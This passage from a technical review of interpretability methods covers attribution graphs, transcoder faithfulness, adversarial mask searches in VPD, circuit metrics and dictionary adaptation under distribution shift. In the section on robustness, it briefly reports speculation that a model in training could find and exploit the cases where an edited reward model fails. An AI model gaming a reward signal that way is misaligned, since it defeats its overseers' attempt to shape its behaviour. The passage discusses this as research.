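Some of the agreement is also almost guaranteed. With attention patterns fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later feature's input is its activation multiplied by a constant. If the researchers alter the first feature at every layer up to the one the second feature reads, the second feature's input must change by the amount the graph predicts. This would happen even if the original model used neither feature, because the researchers measure the second feature by applying the transcoder's encoder to the original model's residual stream.

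Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the score of a token. Suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, but whether C and the token's score also fall depends on how the original model's MLPs respond. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these indirect effects are the real test. A correlation calculated only from them would be more informative than one that also includes direct effects.

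### Why the case studies look more convincing

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the mechanisms in individual graphs, and the results were often strikingly good. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and its graph has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently output 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9. Suppressing features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to itself, so the researchers warn against reading too much into such results.

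Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that results like these seem to conflict with how quickly agreement fades in the average tests. Several differences between the experiments help explain the discrepancy.

The case studies usually change a group of related features at once, which the researchers call a supernode. Grouping can average out errors in individual features. Suppose six features have the same true effect, and the graph's prediction for each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that effect. If the errors are independent, the prediction for the group has a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The group then behaves much as the graph predicts, even though no single feature does.

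The researchers also try several layer ranges for each group and use the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable when a feature writes to many layers and nobody knows in advance where it matters most, but it makes the test easier to pass by chance. If an intervention had no real effect, the largest of 17 independent, noisy measurements would still be about 1.8 standard deviations above zero on average. Measurements from overlapping ranges aren't independent, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

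The interventions are also often very strong. Removing a feature would be the most natural test, but the researchers often have to set features to a negative multiple of their original value before the output changes much. In the formula above, setting $M$ to −1 makes a change twice as large as removal, and setting it to −5 makes one six times as large. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppressing the feature that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect at −1 but a clear effect at −5.

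Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such large changes because each experiment captures only part of a mechanism. For example, the group for A as the second letter contained only one feature, while the group for D as the first letter contained six. If the transcoder has missed some features, suppressing the ones it found leaves the rest of the mechanism working. But feature activations are never negative on real text, so every negative multiple is an out-of-distribution intervention. A strong enough push in a relevant direction may also change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction the way the graph shows.

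Finally, the case studies use a more lenient test of success, which is mostly whether a feature or an output goes up or down as expected. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the wrong magnitude can still have the right sign for the most important changes.

The case studies are still useful evidence. The answer of 98 is hard to explain unless the model handles the last digit separately, and a graph that only matched the model's outputs would not be expected to predict it. The case studies support broad claims about groups of features, but the average tests show that finer claims are less reliable. The researchers take a similar view, considering their circuit descriptions possibly accurate "at a very coarse level", with reasonably good predictions for effects a few layers after a perturbation and much worse ones many layers later. Ideally, they write, a graph would predict how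 changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

Checking more case studies by hand wouldn't easily fill this gap. Šekrst and Geld point out that each graph takes a lot of human effort, while people use the production model billions of times a day. Automatic tests such as the perturbation comparison can cover far more features and prompts, though each result is harder to interpret.

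### When equal outputs hide different circuits

*How Far Can Observation Take Us?* uses a much smaller network to show what interventions can add and where they stop helping. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, and was trained to compute XOR. It is small enough that the researchers could list every subcircuit, which is what remains after deleting some neurons and connections. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, and in many pairs of these, neither subcircuit was part of the other.

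They tried to separate the best two subcircuits, 34 and 44, using outputs alone. They added noise to the inputs, and then used inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). Neither test gave a clear winner. When they trained another network without noise, subcircuit 44 did better on noisy inputs, but subcircuit 47 did better on the distant ones.

The researchers then changed the activations of individual neurons. Because each subcircuit contains some of the full network's own neurons, they could change the same neuron in both and compare the outputs, which is simpler than finding a matching change for a transcoder. The results depended on which neuron they changed and how far:

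| Neuron changed | Within its normal range | Far outside its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| In both the subcircuit and the full network | Subcircuit 34 matched the full network slightly better | Most subcircuits passed |
| Only in the full network | Both subcircuits passed | Every subcircuit failed |

The extreme changes were least useful for choosing between the two, since nearly every subcircuit passed one of these tests and all of them failed the other. The subcircuits probably passed because the neurons use tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs. For example, at an input of 0.5, $\tanh(x)$ is 0.46 and $\tanh(2x)$ is 0.76, but at an input of 5, both are above 0.999. Large steering factors in a language model could similarly hide differences if they push a component to a limit.

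The failures show that a neuron deleted from an explanation as unimportant can still matter at extreme values, even if it doesn't matter at its normal ones. This is a fault in the explanation only if the explanation was supposed to cover extreme values.

In a follow-up, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the researchers ran the network on two different inputs and transplanted activations from one run into the other. They first tested whether transplanting a subcircuit's activations was enough to carry the answer across, and whether replacing them destroyed the answer. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on both tests. The researchers then ran the same tests on everything outside the subcircuit, which should have little influence if the explanation is complete. Subcircuit 34 did best on both.

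But "subcircuit 34" specifies only which neurons to keep. Several versions of it keep different connections between those neurons, and all received the same scores. Even in a network with four hidden neurons, where the researchers could test every candidate, these interventions ruled out some explanations but left more than one. With a language model, nobody can list all the alternatives, so a replacement that passes every perturbation test may be one of many that would pass.

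### Repeating the interventions on open models

Anthropic's 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku aren't public, so outside researchers have to repeat Anthropic's experiments on other models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to do this with the case study of how a language model writes rhyming poetry, from *Circuit Tracing*'s companion paper. The original study described features for a planned rhyming word that are active at the line break, before the model writes the line ending in that word.

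The repeat study used open models and open CLTs. It reproduced the shape of the original's intervention curve but did not find the features for planned words at the line break. The researchers therefore claim to have reproduced only the effect, not the mechanism behind it. The features might appear only in larger models, and the researchers propose looking for the smallest model that has them, which would mean testing models with more than 2.6 billion parameters. The open CLTs may instead have missed the features. Activation patching could test this, because it copies activations between runs and needs no transcoder.

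The researchers also had to guess several experimental settings, because the original paper did not report steering strengths or baseline probabilities and presented its results in interactive figures instead of as numbers. Steering strength is especially important because a feature for a word may directly raise that word's score, so strong enough steering could make the model say "rabbit" even if it had planned nothing. The researchers warn more generally that an intervention can confound the behaviour used to measure it.

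Repeating the perturbation comparison would avoid some of these difficulties, because it compares activations at every layer and doesn't rely on a change in the text. The results would still have to include the size of each perturbation, because the same transcoder could score quite differently on small and large ones. A tiny change may leave every feature on the same side of its threshold, while a large one can activate combinations of features that never occur in real text.

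## Ablations chosen to break the explanation

Anthropic's tests on the 18-layer model averaged over many perturbations and did not search for the ones whose effects its graphs predict worst. Bushnaq and colleagues built such a search into VPD, the method whose loss stayed steady when they changed the replacement protocol. VPD works on pieces of the model's own weight matrices, in attention layers as well as MLPs, so it is not a transcoder.

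VPD explains an input by listing the parts that matter there, which implies that the other parts don't. Under VPD's strict standard, the output should stay the same if we remove any combination of the unlisted parts, wholly or partly.

### Parts that cancel and parts that duplicate

A simpler test would remove all the unlisted parts together. Suppose part A adds 5 to a token's logit and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only had to pass this test could leave both off its list. But removing only A lowers the logit by 5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 0.7%. The model uses both parts, so a researcher who trusted the list would badly mispredict the effect of editing one of them.

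Duplicate parts behave in the opposite way. Suppose that C and D can each supply the same 5 units, and that either is enough.

| Pair | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, which cancel | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| C and D, which duplicate each other | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Under the strict standard, the list must include both A and B. It needs only one of C and D, because the output then stays the same whatever happens to the other. A list can therefore meet the standard but omit a backup mechanism.

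Removing parts one at a time can also mislead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows this with a toy network that outputs $x_2$, one of its two inputs. One candidate explanation has three parts joined by XOR, $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1$, in which the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any single part gives wrong answers, so all three seem necessary, but removing both copies of $x_1$ together leaves the output unchanged.

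### How VPD works

VPD tests a set of parts in four steps:

1. **Split the weights.** It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder $\Delta$:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

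2. **Predict what matters.** A second network reads the model's hidden activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

3. **Choose the masks.** A mask $m_c$ says how much of a subcomponent to keep, and it can be anywhere between $g_c$ and 1:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength, one with an importance of 0.6 keeps at least 60%, and one with an importance of 0 can keep any amount or none.

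4. **Run the masked model.** It multiplies each part by its mask, adds the parts up to make new weights $W'(m)$, and compares the predictions with the original's.

The masked reconstruction loss, averaged over $B$ passages of text $x_b$, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_b \mid W)\,\big\|\,f(x_b \mid W'_b(m))\big),$$

where $f$ gives the model's predictions. This should be small for every permitted set of masks, but there are far too many to try. The researchers train on two samples instead. For random masks, they draw each $r_c$ uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, they use gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts all the $r_c$ in the direction that increases the loss and returns any that leave the permitted range to its edge.

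Other terms in the training loss favour few important subcomponents and a small remainder. One of these terms also penalises a single subcomponent that matters half the time more heavily than two that each matter a quarter of the time, to discourage VPD from combining unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent.

Random masks alone would miss many faults. Suppose there are 100 cancelling pairs, and in each pair one part adds 0.05 to a logit and the other subtracts 0.05. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.2, because the changes mostly cancel. The worst masks remove every negative part and keep every positive one, which shifts it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial loss, gradient ascent could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

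### What the search found

In the 67-million-parameter model, VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 had an importance above 0 at each token. The researchers measured the cross-entropy loss with several kinds of mask, leaving out the remainder each time.

| Parts kept | Cross-entropy loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
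| All subcomponents, whole | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The splitting loses almost nothing. Random masks do less damage than removing all the unimportant parts, probably because they keep half of each unimportant part on average. The last two rows use rounded masks, which keep a part whole or remove it entirely. A loss of 2.94 corresponds to recovering about 12% of pretraining compute. Bushnaq and colleagues note that training on rounded masks could have made those scores almost perfect, but wouldn't have shown that VPD captured more of the model's computation.

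They report the adversarial results as KL divergence from the original model, using 128 passages of 512 tokens.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The permitted masks are the same in every row, and extra steps only make the search for harmful ones more thorough. Random masks gave a KL divergence of 0.24 in a test that masked a random selection of the matrices, and the 20-step search gave more than three times that. A model that ignored the text and guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. The 160-step search therefore left the model much worse than guessing, without removing anything that VPD had marked as important.

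VPD was built for this test but passes only a weak version of it. Bushnaq and colleagues say their decomposition isn't as robust as they would like and expect that a better search during training could improve it substantially.

### How much robustness is enough

The researchers want robustness mainly so that they can combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. They illustrate the danger with a lookup table that gives every training input its own part. Suppose a model has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2. A lookup table for three inputs could have three parts, each with a weight of 2, and a remainder of −4, for a total of 2. On each input, that input's part alone gives the right output. But if we combine the explanations of the first two inputs, the weight becomes 4 and every output doubles. The strict test rejects this table because, on the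 first input, it permits masks that keep the second part as well.

More generally, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the parts that matter on inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights in part $i$. Combining the explanations requires

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big),$$

and the same for $x_2$.

This condition is much weaker than the strict standard, because it concerns only one set of masks for each pair of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, each has 999 such combinations to check, whereas the roughly 9,800 parts in use that don't matter at a typical token can be kept or removed in more than $2^{9{,}700}$ ways. The failure at 160 steps therefore doesn't show that explanations can't be combined, since the bad masks might not resemble any combination of real explanations. We could test this directly by running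 the model on many inputs with the parts from two explanations, then ten, then a hundred. The loss is 2.94 with only an input's own parts and 2.72 with every part, but it could be much higher somewhere in between. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations, and suggest that future searches could focus on masks built from the parts that matter on other inputs.

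They also argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In superposition, circuits that the model isn't using still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each shift a logit up or down by 0.01 at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3. A mask that removes all the negative contributions raises it by about 5, but we wouldn't want to list 500 unused circuits as important because of that.

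This looks very much like the 100 cancelling pairs. The researchers tell such cases apart by checking whether the same masks do damage on many inputs. Noise changes from one input to the next, so masks tuned to one passage mostly fail on another. If the search in this example had to use the same masks for 128 passages, the average shift would fall from 5 to about 0.35. A systematic fault, such as a pair that cancels on every input, would remain just as easy to exploit.

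The search that produced the KL results used the same choices of $r_c$ for all 128 passages, so noise specific to single passages is unlikely to explain a KL divergence of 25. The search could still have tuned its masks to that batch as a whole. We could check this by applying the masks to new text.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations people would actually perform. Someone removing a model's knowledge of biology would be very unlikely to accidentally pick the masks that ruin its predictions about other subjects. This argument is reasonable for edits people choose by hand, but less so if something is optimising against the edited model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give the example of a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training. They speculate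 that if researchers edit the reward model to match human values better, the model in training might find the cases where the edit fails.

The test may also be stricter than necessary because it treats each rank-one piece separately. If a real mechanism consists of two pieces, the search can remove one and keep the other, although nobody editing the model would want to do that.

### The score depends on the ablation

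Earlier research on circuits had a related problem. A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that researchers believe performs a task. They usually test it by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that each used a different procedure.

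Miller and colleagues' main case was a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should end in "Mary". The circuit's score is the difference between the two names' logits when only the circuit is working, as a percentage of the same difference in the full model. The original researchers reported a score of 87% after replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with averages over prompts containing three different names. Miller and colleagues changed one detail of this procedure at a time.

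| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more prompts when calculating the replacement values | Higher |
| Take the percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

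A score over 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it isn't better than a score of 100%.

The last change can have a large effect. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. The percentages for real prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating both the average and the worst case.

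They trace part of the disagreement to what each ablation removes. One example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Setting that connection to zero removes this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing the model uses, so the connection can be left out. Both answers are right because zero ablation tests what the model needs to do the task from scratch, while swapping in another prompt's activations tests only what it needs to tell the prompts apart. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the ablation used to find it matched the one that defined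 it.

VPD scales weights, so it doesn't have to choose a replacement activation. It still chooses a baseline, because removing a part means setting its weights to zero. A part that writes the same useful constant on every input would therefore count as important in VPD but not in a test that swaps activations between prompts.

More recent papers still differ in how they ablate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores circuits by mean-ablating everything outside them, averaged over a dataset. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses mean ablation, because swapping activations between prompts gave good scores to circuits the researchers found unsatisfying. They say their circuits still fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces an activation with any other value that is equivalent under the explanation. *Many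 Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that most studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, which can inflate scores by letting the circuit use connections the discovery method never identified.

### Searching for the worst case in a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which identified the GPT-2 circuit, had already tried a search of its own. It removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the remaining logit differences. If the circuit is complete, the two should be close whichever of its heads are removed. They were close for ten random sets of heads and for whole groups of heads with the same role. But a search that built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap, found a gap of 3.09. This is 87% of the full model's logit difference, coincidentally the same percentage as the circuit's headline score.

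A backup mechanism outside the circuit would produce a gap like this. If D is the backup for C, removing C from both leaves the full model with D but the circuit with neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same definition of completeness.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for bad inputs instead of bad combinations of parts. For each of three published circuits, they paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, and calculated the KL divergence between circuit and model for all million pairs.

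| Circuit | Mean KL | Highest KL |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Completing a function's documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Some of the failures followed a pattern. For the first circuit, the worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. For the third, the worst pairs had an obvious cause. The prompt had a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the replacement activations came from a prompt with an early year. In the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model still agreed on the most likely answer.

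These figures also depend on the choice of ablation. The original tests of the first circuit changed only the names between paired prompts, while this test also let the place and the object differ. Some of the divergence may therefore come from information about the other prompt's place and object, which the circuit was not meant to exclude.

Random sampling can give reliable information about rare failures, but not about the worst one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough for an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. No number of samples from an unknown distribution gives such a bound on the maximum. Gradient ascent has a similar limit, since failing to find a bad mask doesn't prove that none exists.

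Hadad and colleagues get such proofs from neural network verifiers, programs that can establish a property for every point in a continuous region. In their test, the activations outside the circuit can take only values that inputs from a chosen region produce, and for all such values the circuit's output must stay within a fixed distance of the model's. This restriction helps keep the test from being too strict, whereas VPD's search can combine masks in ways that correspond to no real input. Circuits found by ordinary sampling often failed even under tiny perturbations. The experiments used standard vision models from verification research, though, and such proofs would be much harder for a language model.

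### A version for transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues don't report results with adversarial masks for the transcoders in their comparison, and we can't simply apply VPD's test to transcoders. In VPD, an unimportant part is still present in the original model, so the test can fail if that part interferes. But an inactive transcoder feature writes nothing, so masking it has no effect.

Combining the explanations of two inputs, by keeping every feature that is active on either one, would be just as uninformative. The extra features are inactive on the input that doesn't use them, so the output doesn't change. Even the cross-layer transcoder that turned the XOR network into a lookup table would pass this test.

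A better equivalent would use the original model and start from a pruned attribution graph, whose missing features are the ones that the explanation treats as unimportant. With per-layer transcoders, we could let each MLP run normally and subtract part of what the pruned features $P$ write:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \sum_{i \in P_{\ell}} (1 - m_i)\,a_i\,d_i, \qquad 0 \le m_i \le 1 .$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the MLP's output, $a_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. Both $y^{\ell}$ and $a_i$ are recalculated as the altered run proceeds. Gradient ascent would then be used to search for the masks $m_i$ that change the prediction most. Cross-layer transcoders would need more care to avoid removing the same effect twice.

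Large cancelling pairs like A and B should rarely be a problem, because the usual pruning is based on the absolute size of each feature's influence and would keep both. The search would be more useful for finding many small contributions that pruning has discarded one by one. To avoid counting noise against the graph, researchers could require the same masks to break the explanation on several versions of a prompt. They should also report results for random masks and for searches of several lengths, since VPD would have looked fairly robust if its developers had stopped at 20 steps.

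The masks change how much the pruned features add to the output, but they don't test whether the remaining features respond to the same things as the MLP. A transcoder that responds to "Paris" where the MLP responds to "France" could still pass.

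## Text unlike the training data, and a certificate for sparse autoencoders

One prompt that Ameisen and colleagues traced is a deliberately scrambled request for malware. In its attribution graph, almost every node on the scrambled tokens is an error node. So the graph doesn't explain how the model processed those tokens, which is what a researcher studying misuse would most want to know.

New text can take a replacement model outside its training distribution without anyone changing an activation, and it can separate things that always occurred together in training. The transcoder that reads "Paris" instead of "France" makes no error on its training text but would make one on a passage about Lyon. Similarly, an input off the training grid exposed a shortcut in the XOR network. Unlike a perturbation, new text only puts the model in states that real inputs can produce. But it cannot reveal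 some faults, because no available text separates the right cause from the wrong one.

### Simplified models that stop matching

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of failure before cross-layer transcoders existed. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The models have to predict which closing bracket comes next. In "([])", for example, the square bracket has to close before the round one.

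The trained models seem to solve this in two steps. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second layer's attention head uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An attention head does this by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one, and it attends most to the positions where the two match best. The researchers simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

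- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most.
- **Clustering.** They replaced each query and key with the nearest of a fixed set of typical vectors.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several.

They fitted the first two simplifications to 1,000 training sequences, while the third uses no data. They then tested the models on patterns of opening and closing brackets seen in training, on new patterns, and on deeper nesting. The original models were perfect or nearly perfect on both the seen and new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

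With the queries and keys reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns but often differed on new ones. A researcher who had checked only familiar patterns would have trusted the simplified model and wrongly predicted that the original would fail on new patterns.

Clustering could cause such a failure. If the typical vectors cover depths 1 to 10, the simplified model has to treat a bracket at depth 12 as if it were at one of those depths, perhaps 10. It may then match the wrong bracket even if the original model distinguishes the two depths.

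One-hot attention matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting. The mismatch is also a failure of faithfulness, since it would lead a researcher to overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting. Building the simplified model without training data therefore didn't guarantee that it would match the original.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets up to three deep, then tested them on deeper Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps tended to be larger where the model had to use one particular feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where several nearby clues pointed to the same answer. If this pattern also holds for transcoders, an average over ordinary text would hide the largest failures,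 because much of such text is predictable from several clues.

These experiments simplified attention heads and didn't use sparse dictionaries, so we can't infer from them how often transcoders fail on new text. They do show that a simplified model can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs yet differ greatly from it on other inputs that the original handles well.

### Adapting a dictionary to new text

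In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation for why SAEs and transcoders do worse on new text, and a quick repair. On any body of text, a layer's activations are largest along certain directions. A dictionary trained on one body of text learns to produce outputs mostly along that text's directions, which may be the wrong ones for another.

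To measure the mismatch, they take the $r$ directions along which the new activations $h$ are largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of $M = \mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}]$. They also take the $r$ leading directions of the decoder. If $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ are the projections onto these two subspaces, the "faithfulness gap" is

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F .$$

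It is 0 if the subspaces are the same and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are at right angles. The gap limits how much of the activations a projection onto the decoder's subspace loses. Let $\mathcal{L}(\Pi)$ be the average squared length that a projection removes, and let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $M$. Then

$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) - \mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2 .$$

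In two dimensions with $r = 1$, the two bounds are equal. Suppose the new activations have an average squared length of 9 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it. Projecting onto the first direction loses 1 of the 10 units. If the decoder's leading direction is 30 degrees away, $\Delta^2$ is 0.5, so projecting onto the decoder's direction instead loses 2 more units, for a total of 3.

The faithfulness gap depends on the directions in which activations are large. A model may make little use of such a direction, so despite its name, the gap doesn't measure whether two models compute in the same way. A large gap also doesn't mean that the dictionary can't represent the new text, because a dictionary with 24,576 features in 768 dimensions can normally write in any direction.

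The measured gaps fit the explanation better for transcoders than for SAEs. Lim and colleagues used $r = 64$, for which the largest possible gap is 11.3. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would have a gap of about 10.8. The transcoder's gap was 5.9 on its training distribution, 6.2 on newer web text and 9.8 on financial filings. The SAE's gap was already 9.8 on its training distribution, so its leading directions were not much better aligned than random ones even before the text changed. Its gap rose to 11.0 on the filings.

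The repair, called the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), changes only the decoder:

1. Collect activations from the new text, find their leading directions, and rotate the decoder's leading directions onto them. Of all the rotations that do this, GAE uses the one that changes the decoder least.
2. Refit the decoder by linear regression so that the existing feature activations reconstruct the new activations as well as possible, with penalties for moving far from the result of step 1.

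The encoder is unchanged, so the same features are active with the same strengths. Both steps have exact formulas and need no gradient descent. Once the settings are chosen, adapting a dictionary takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B. The researchers skipped the second step for some SAEs.

### Scores before and after

Lim and colleagues tested three kinds of new text. FineWeb is web text from after each model's training cutoff, Edgar is a collection of financial filings, and HaluEval contains prompts that tend to make models state falsehoods. Besides the change in cross-entropy loss, they measured normalised comprehensiveness, or nComp:

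$$\text{nComp} = \frac{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{-32}}{|\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\varnothing}|}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{full}}$ is the target token's logit when the model runs on the dictionary's full reconstruction, $\ell_{-32}$ is the logit after removing the top 32 features, and $\ell_{\varnothing}$ is the logit after removing every feature. The researchers treat a higher score as better. The table shows their results for transcoders.

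| Model and text | nComp before | nComp after | Change in loss before | Change in loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, FineWeb | 1.017 | 1.494 | 0.0281 | 0.0167 |
| GPT-2 small, Edgar | 1.025 | 1.618 | 0.0201 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 small, HaluEval | 0.737 | 0.963 | 0.0473 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B, FineWeb | 1.091 | 1.354 | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
| Pythia-1.4B, Edgar | 0.828 | 1.652 | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
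| Pythia-1.4B, HaluEval | 1.021 | 1.693 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |

GAE also did better on nearly every score than retraining the transcoder on 100 million tokens of the new text. On a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the improvement was much smaller. With HaluEval prompts, nComp rose from 0.789 to 0.794, and the change in loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

The nComp results are harder to interpret than the improvement in loss. Suppose the full reconstruction gives the target token a logit of 10, removing every feature lowers it by 4, and removing only the top 32 lowers it by 6. The score is 6/4, or 1.5. A score above 1 means that the remaining features together lower the target token's logit, so it isn't clear why 1.6 should be better than 1.0. All of these runs use the reconstruction, so nComp doesn't compare the features' effects with anything in the original model.

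The nComp scores also show little sign that new text had damaged the transcoders. On unseen text from each model's training corpus, the unadapted transcoders scored 1.011 for GPT-2 small and 0.746 for Pythia. Only one of the six "before" scores in the table is lower than the same model's score on its training corpus. Adaptation also raised the training-corpus scores, to 1.109 and 0.820, so some of its benefit is unrelated to a change of text.

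The researchers chose GAE's settings separately for each kind of text, based on nComp and the change in loss on held-out examples. They tested on different prompts, which is good practice, but choosing settings this way still favours a method on those two scores. The chosen number of directions, $r$, varied widely. For the Pythia SAE it was 4 on two kinds of text and 1,024 on the third, so $r$ is hard to interpret as the number of directions the model uses.

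The strongest reason to doubt the geometric explanation is an experiment that tested GAE's two steps, rotation and refitting, separately. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but lowered nComp from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 but raised nComp to 0.85. The two steps together raised it to 0.96. Closing the gap can evidently help refitting, but closing it without refitting made the transcoder worse.

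### Does the adapted dictionary explain the same computation?

After adaptation, each feature still responds to the same inputs, so researchers would give it the same name. But its output may be different, which could change the arrows in an attribution graph.

In one example, where GPT-2 small predicts "American", Lim and colleagues measured how much three features promoted nationality words relative to unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original decoder and +1.39 with the adapted one, although the features' activations were identical. The two decoders therefore imply opposite effects for the same features. The adapted decoder's result fits the prediction better, but the comparison is biased towards it because the researchers chose the three features with the largest effects under that decoder.

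In a fairer test, the researchers picked features using only the original decoder. On new HaluEval prompts, 93% to 96% of these features' effects kept the same sign after adaptation, and the effects before and after correlated at 0.86 to 0.93. Most features therefore kept roughly the same role, at least for the three concepts tested. The researchers acknowledge that keeping the activations fixed doesn't guarantee a feature's meaning or effects stay the same.

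Adapting the decoder also can't correct a feature that reads the wrong input direction. Suppose we run the "Paris" transcoder on new text where the "France" direction is active for only half the mentions of Paris. The MLP writes $v$ on that half and nothing on the rest. The transcoder writes $v$ every time, so if $v$ has length 1, its average squared error on these tokens is 0.5. Regression would shrink the feature's output to half of $v$, which lowers the average error to 0.25. But the adapted transcoder is now wrong on every one of these tokens, and it still reads "Paris".

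The MLP is the same function on every text, so a transcoder that had learned this function wouldn't need a new decoder for financial filings. If refitting the decoder helps a lot, the original was probably relying on correlations in its training text, and the adapted one may rely on correlations in the new text. An adapted dictionary could still usefully describe one body of text, as long as researchers don't combine its results with those from other versions.

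### Training on the model's own text

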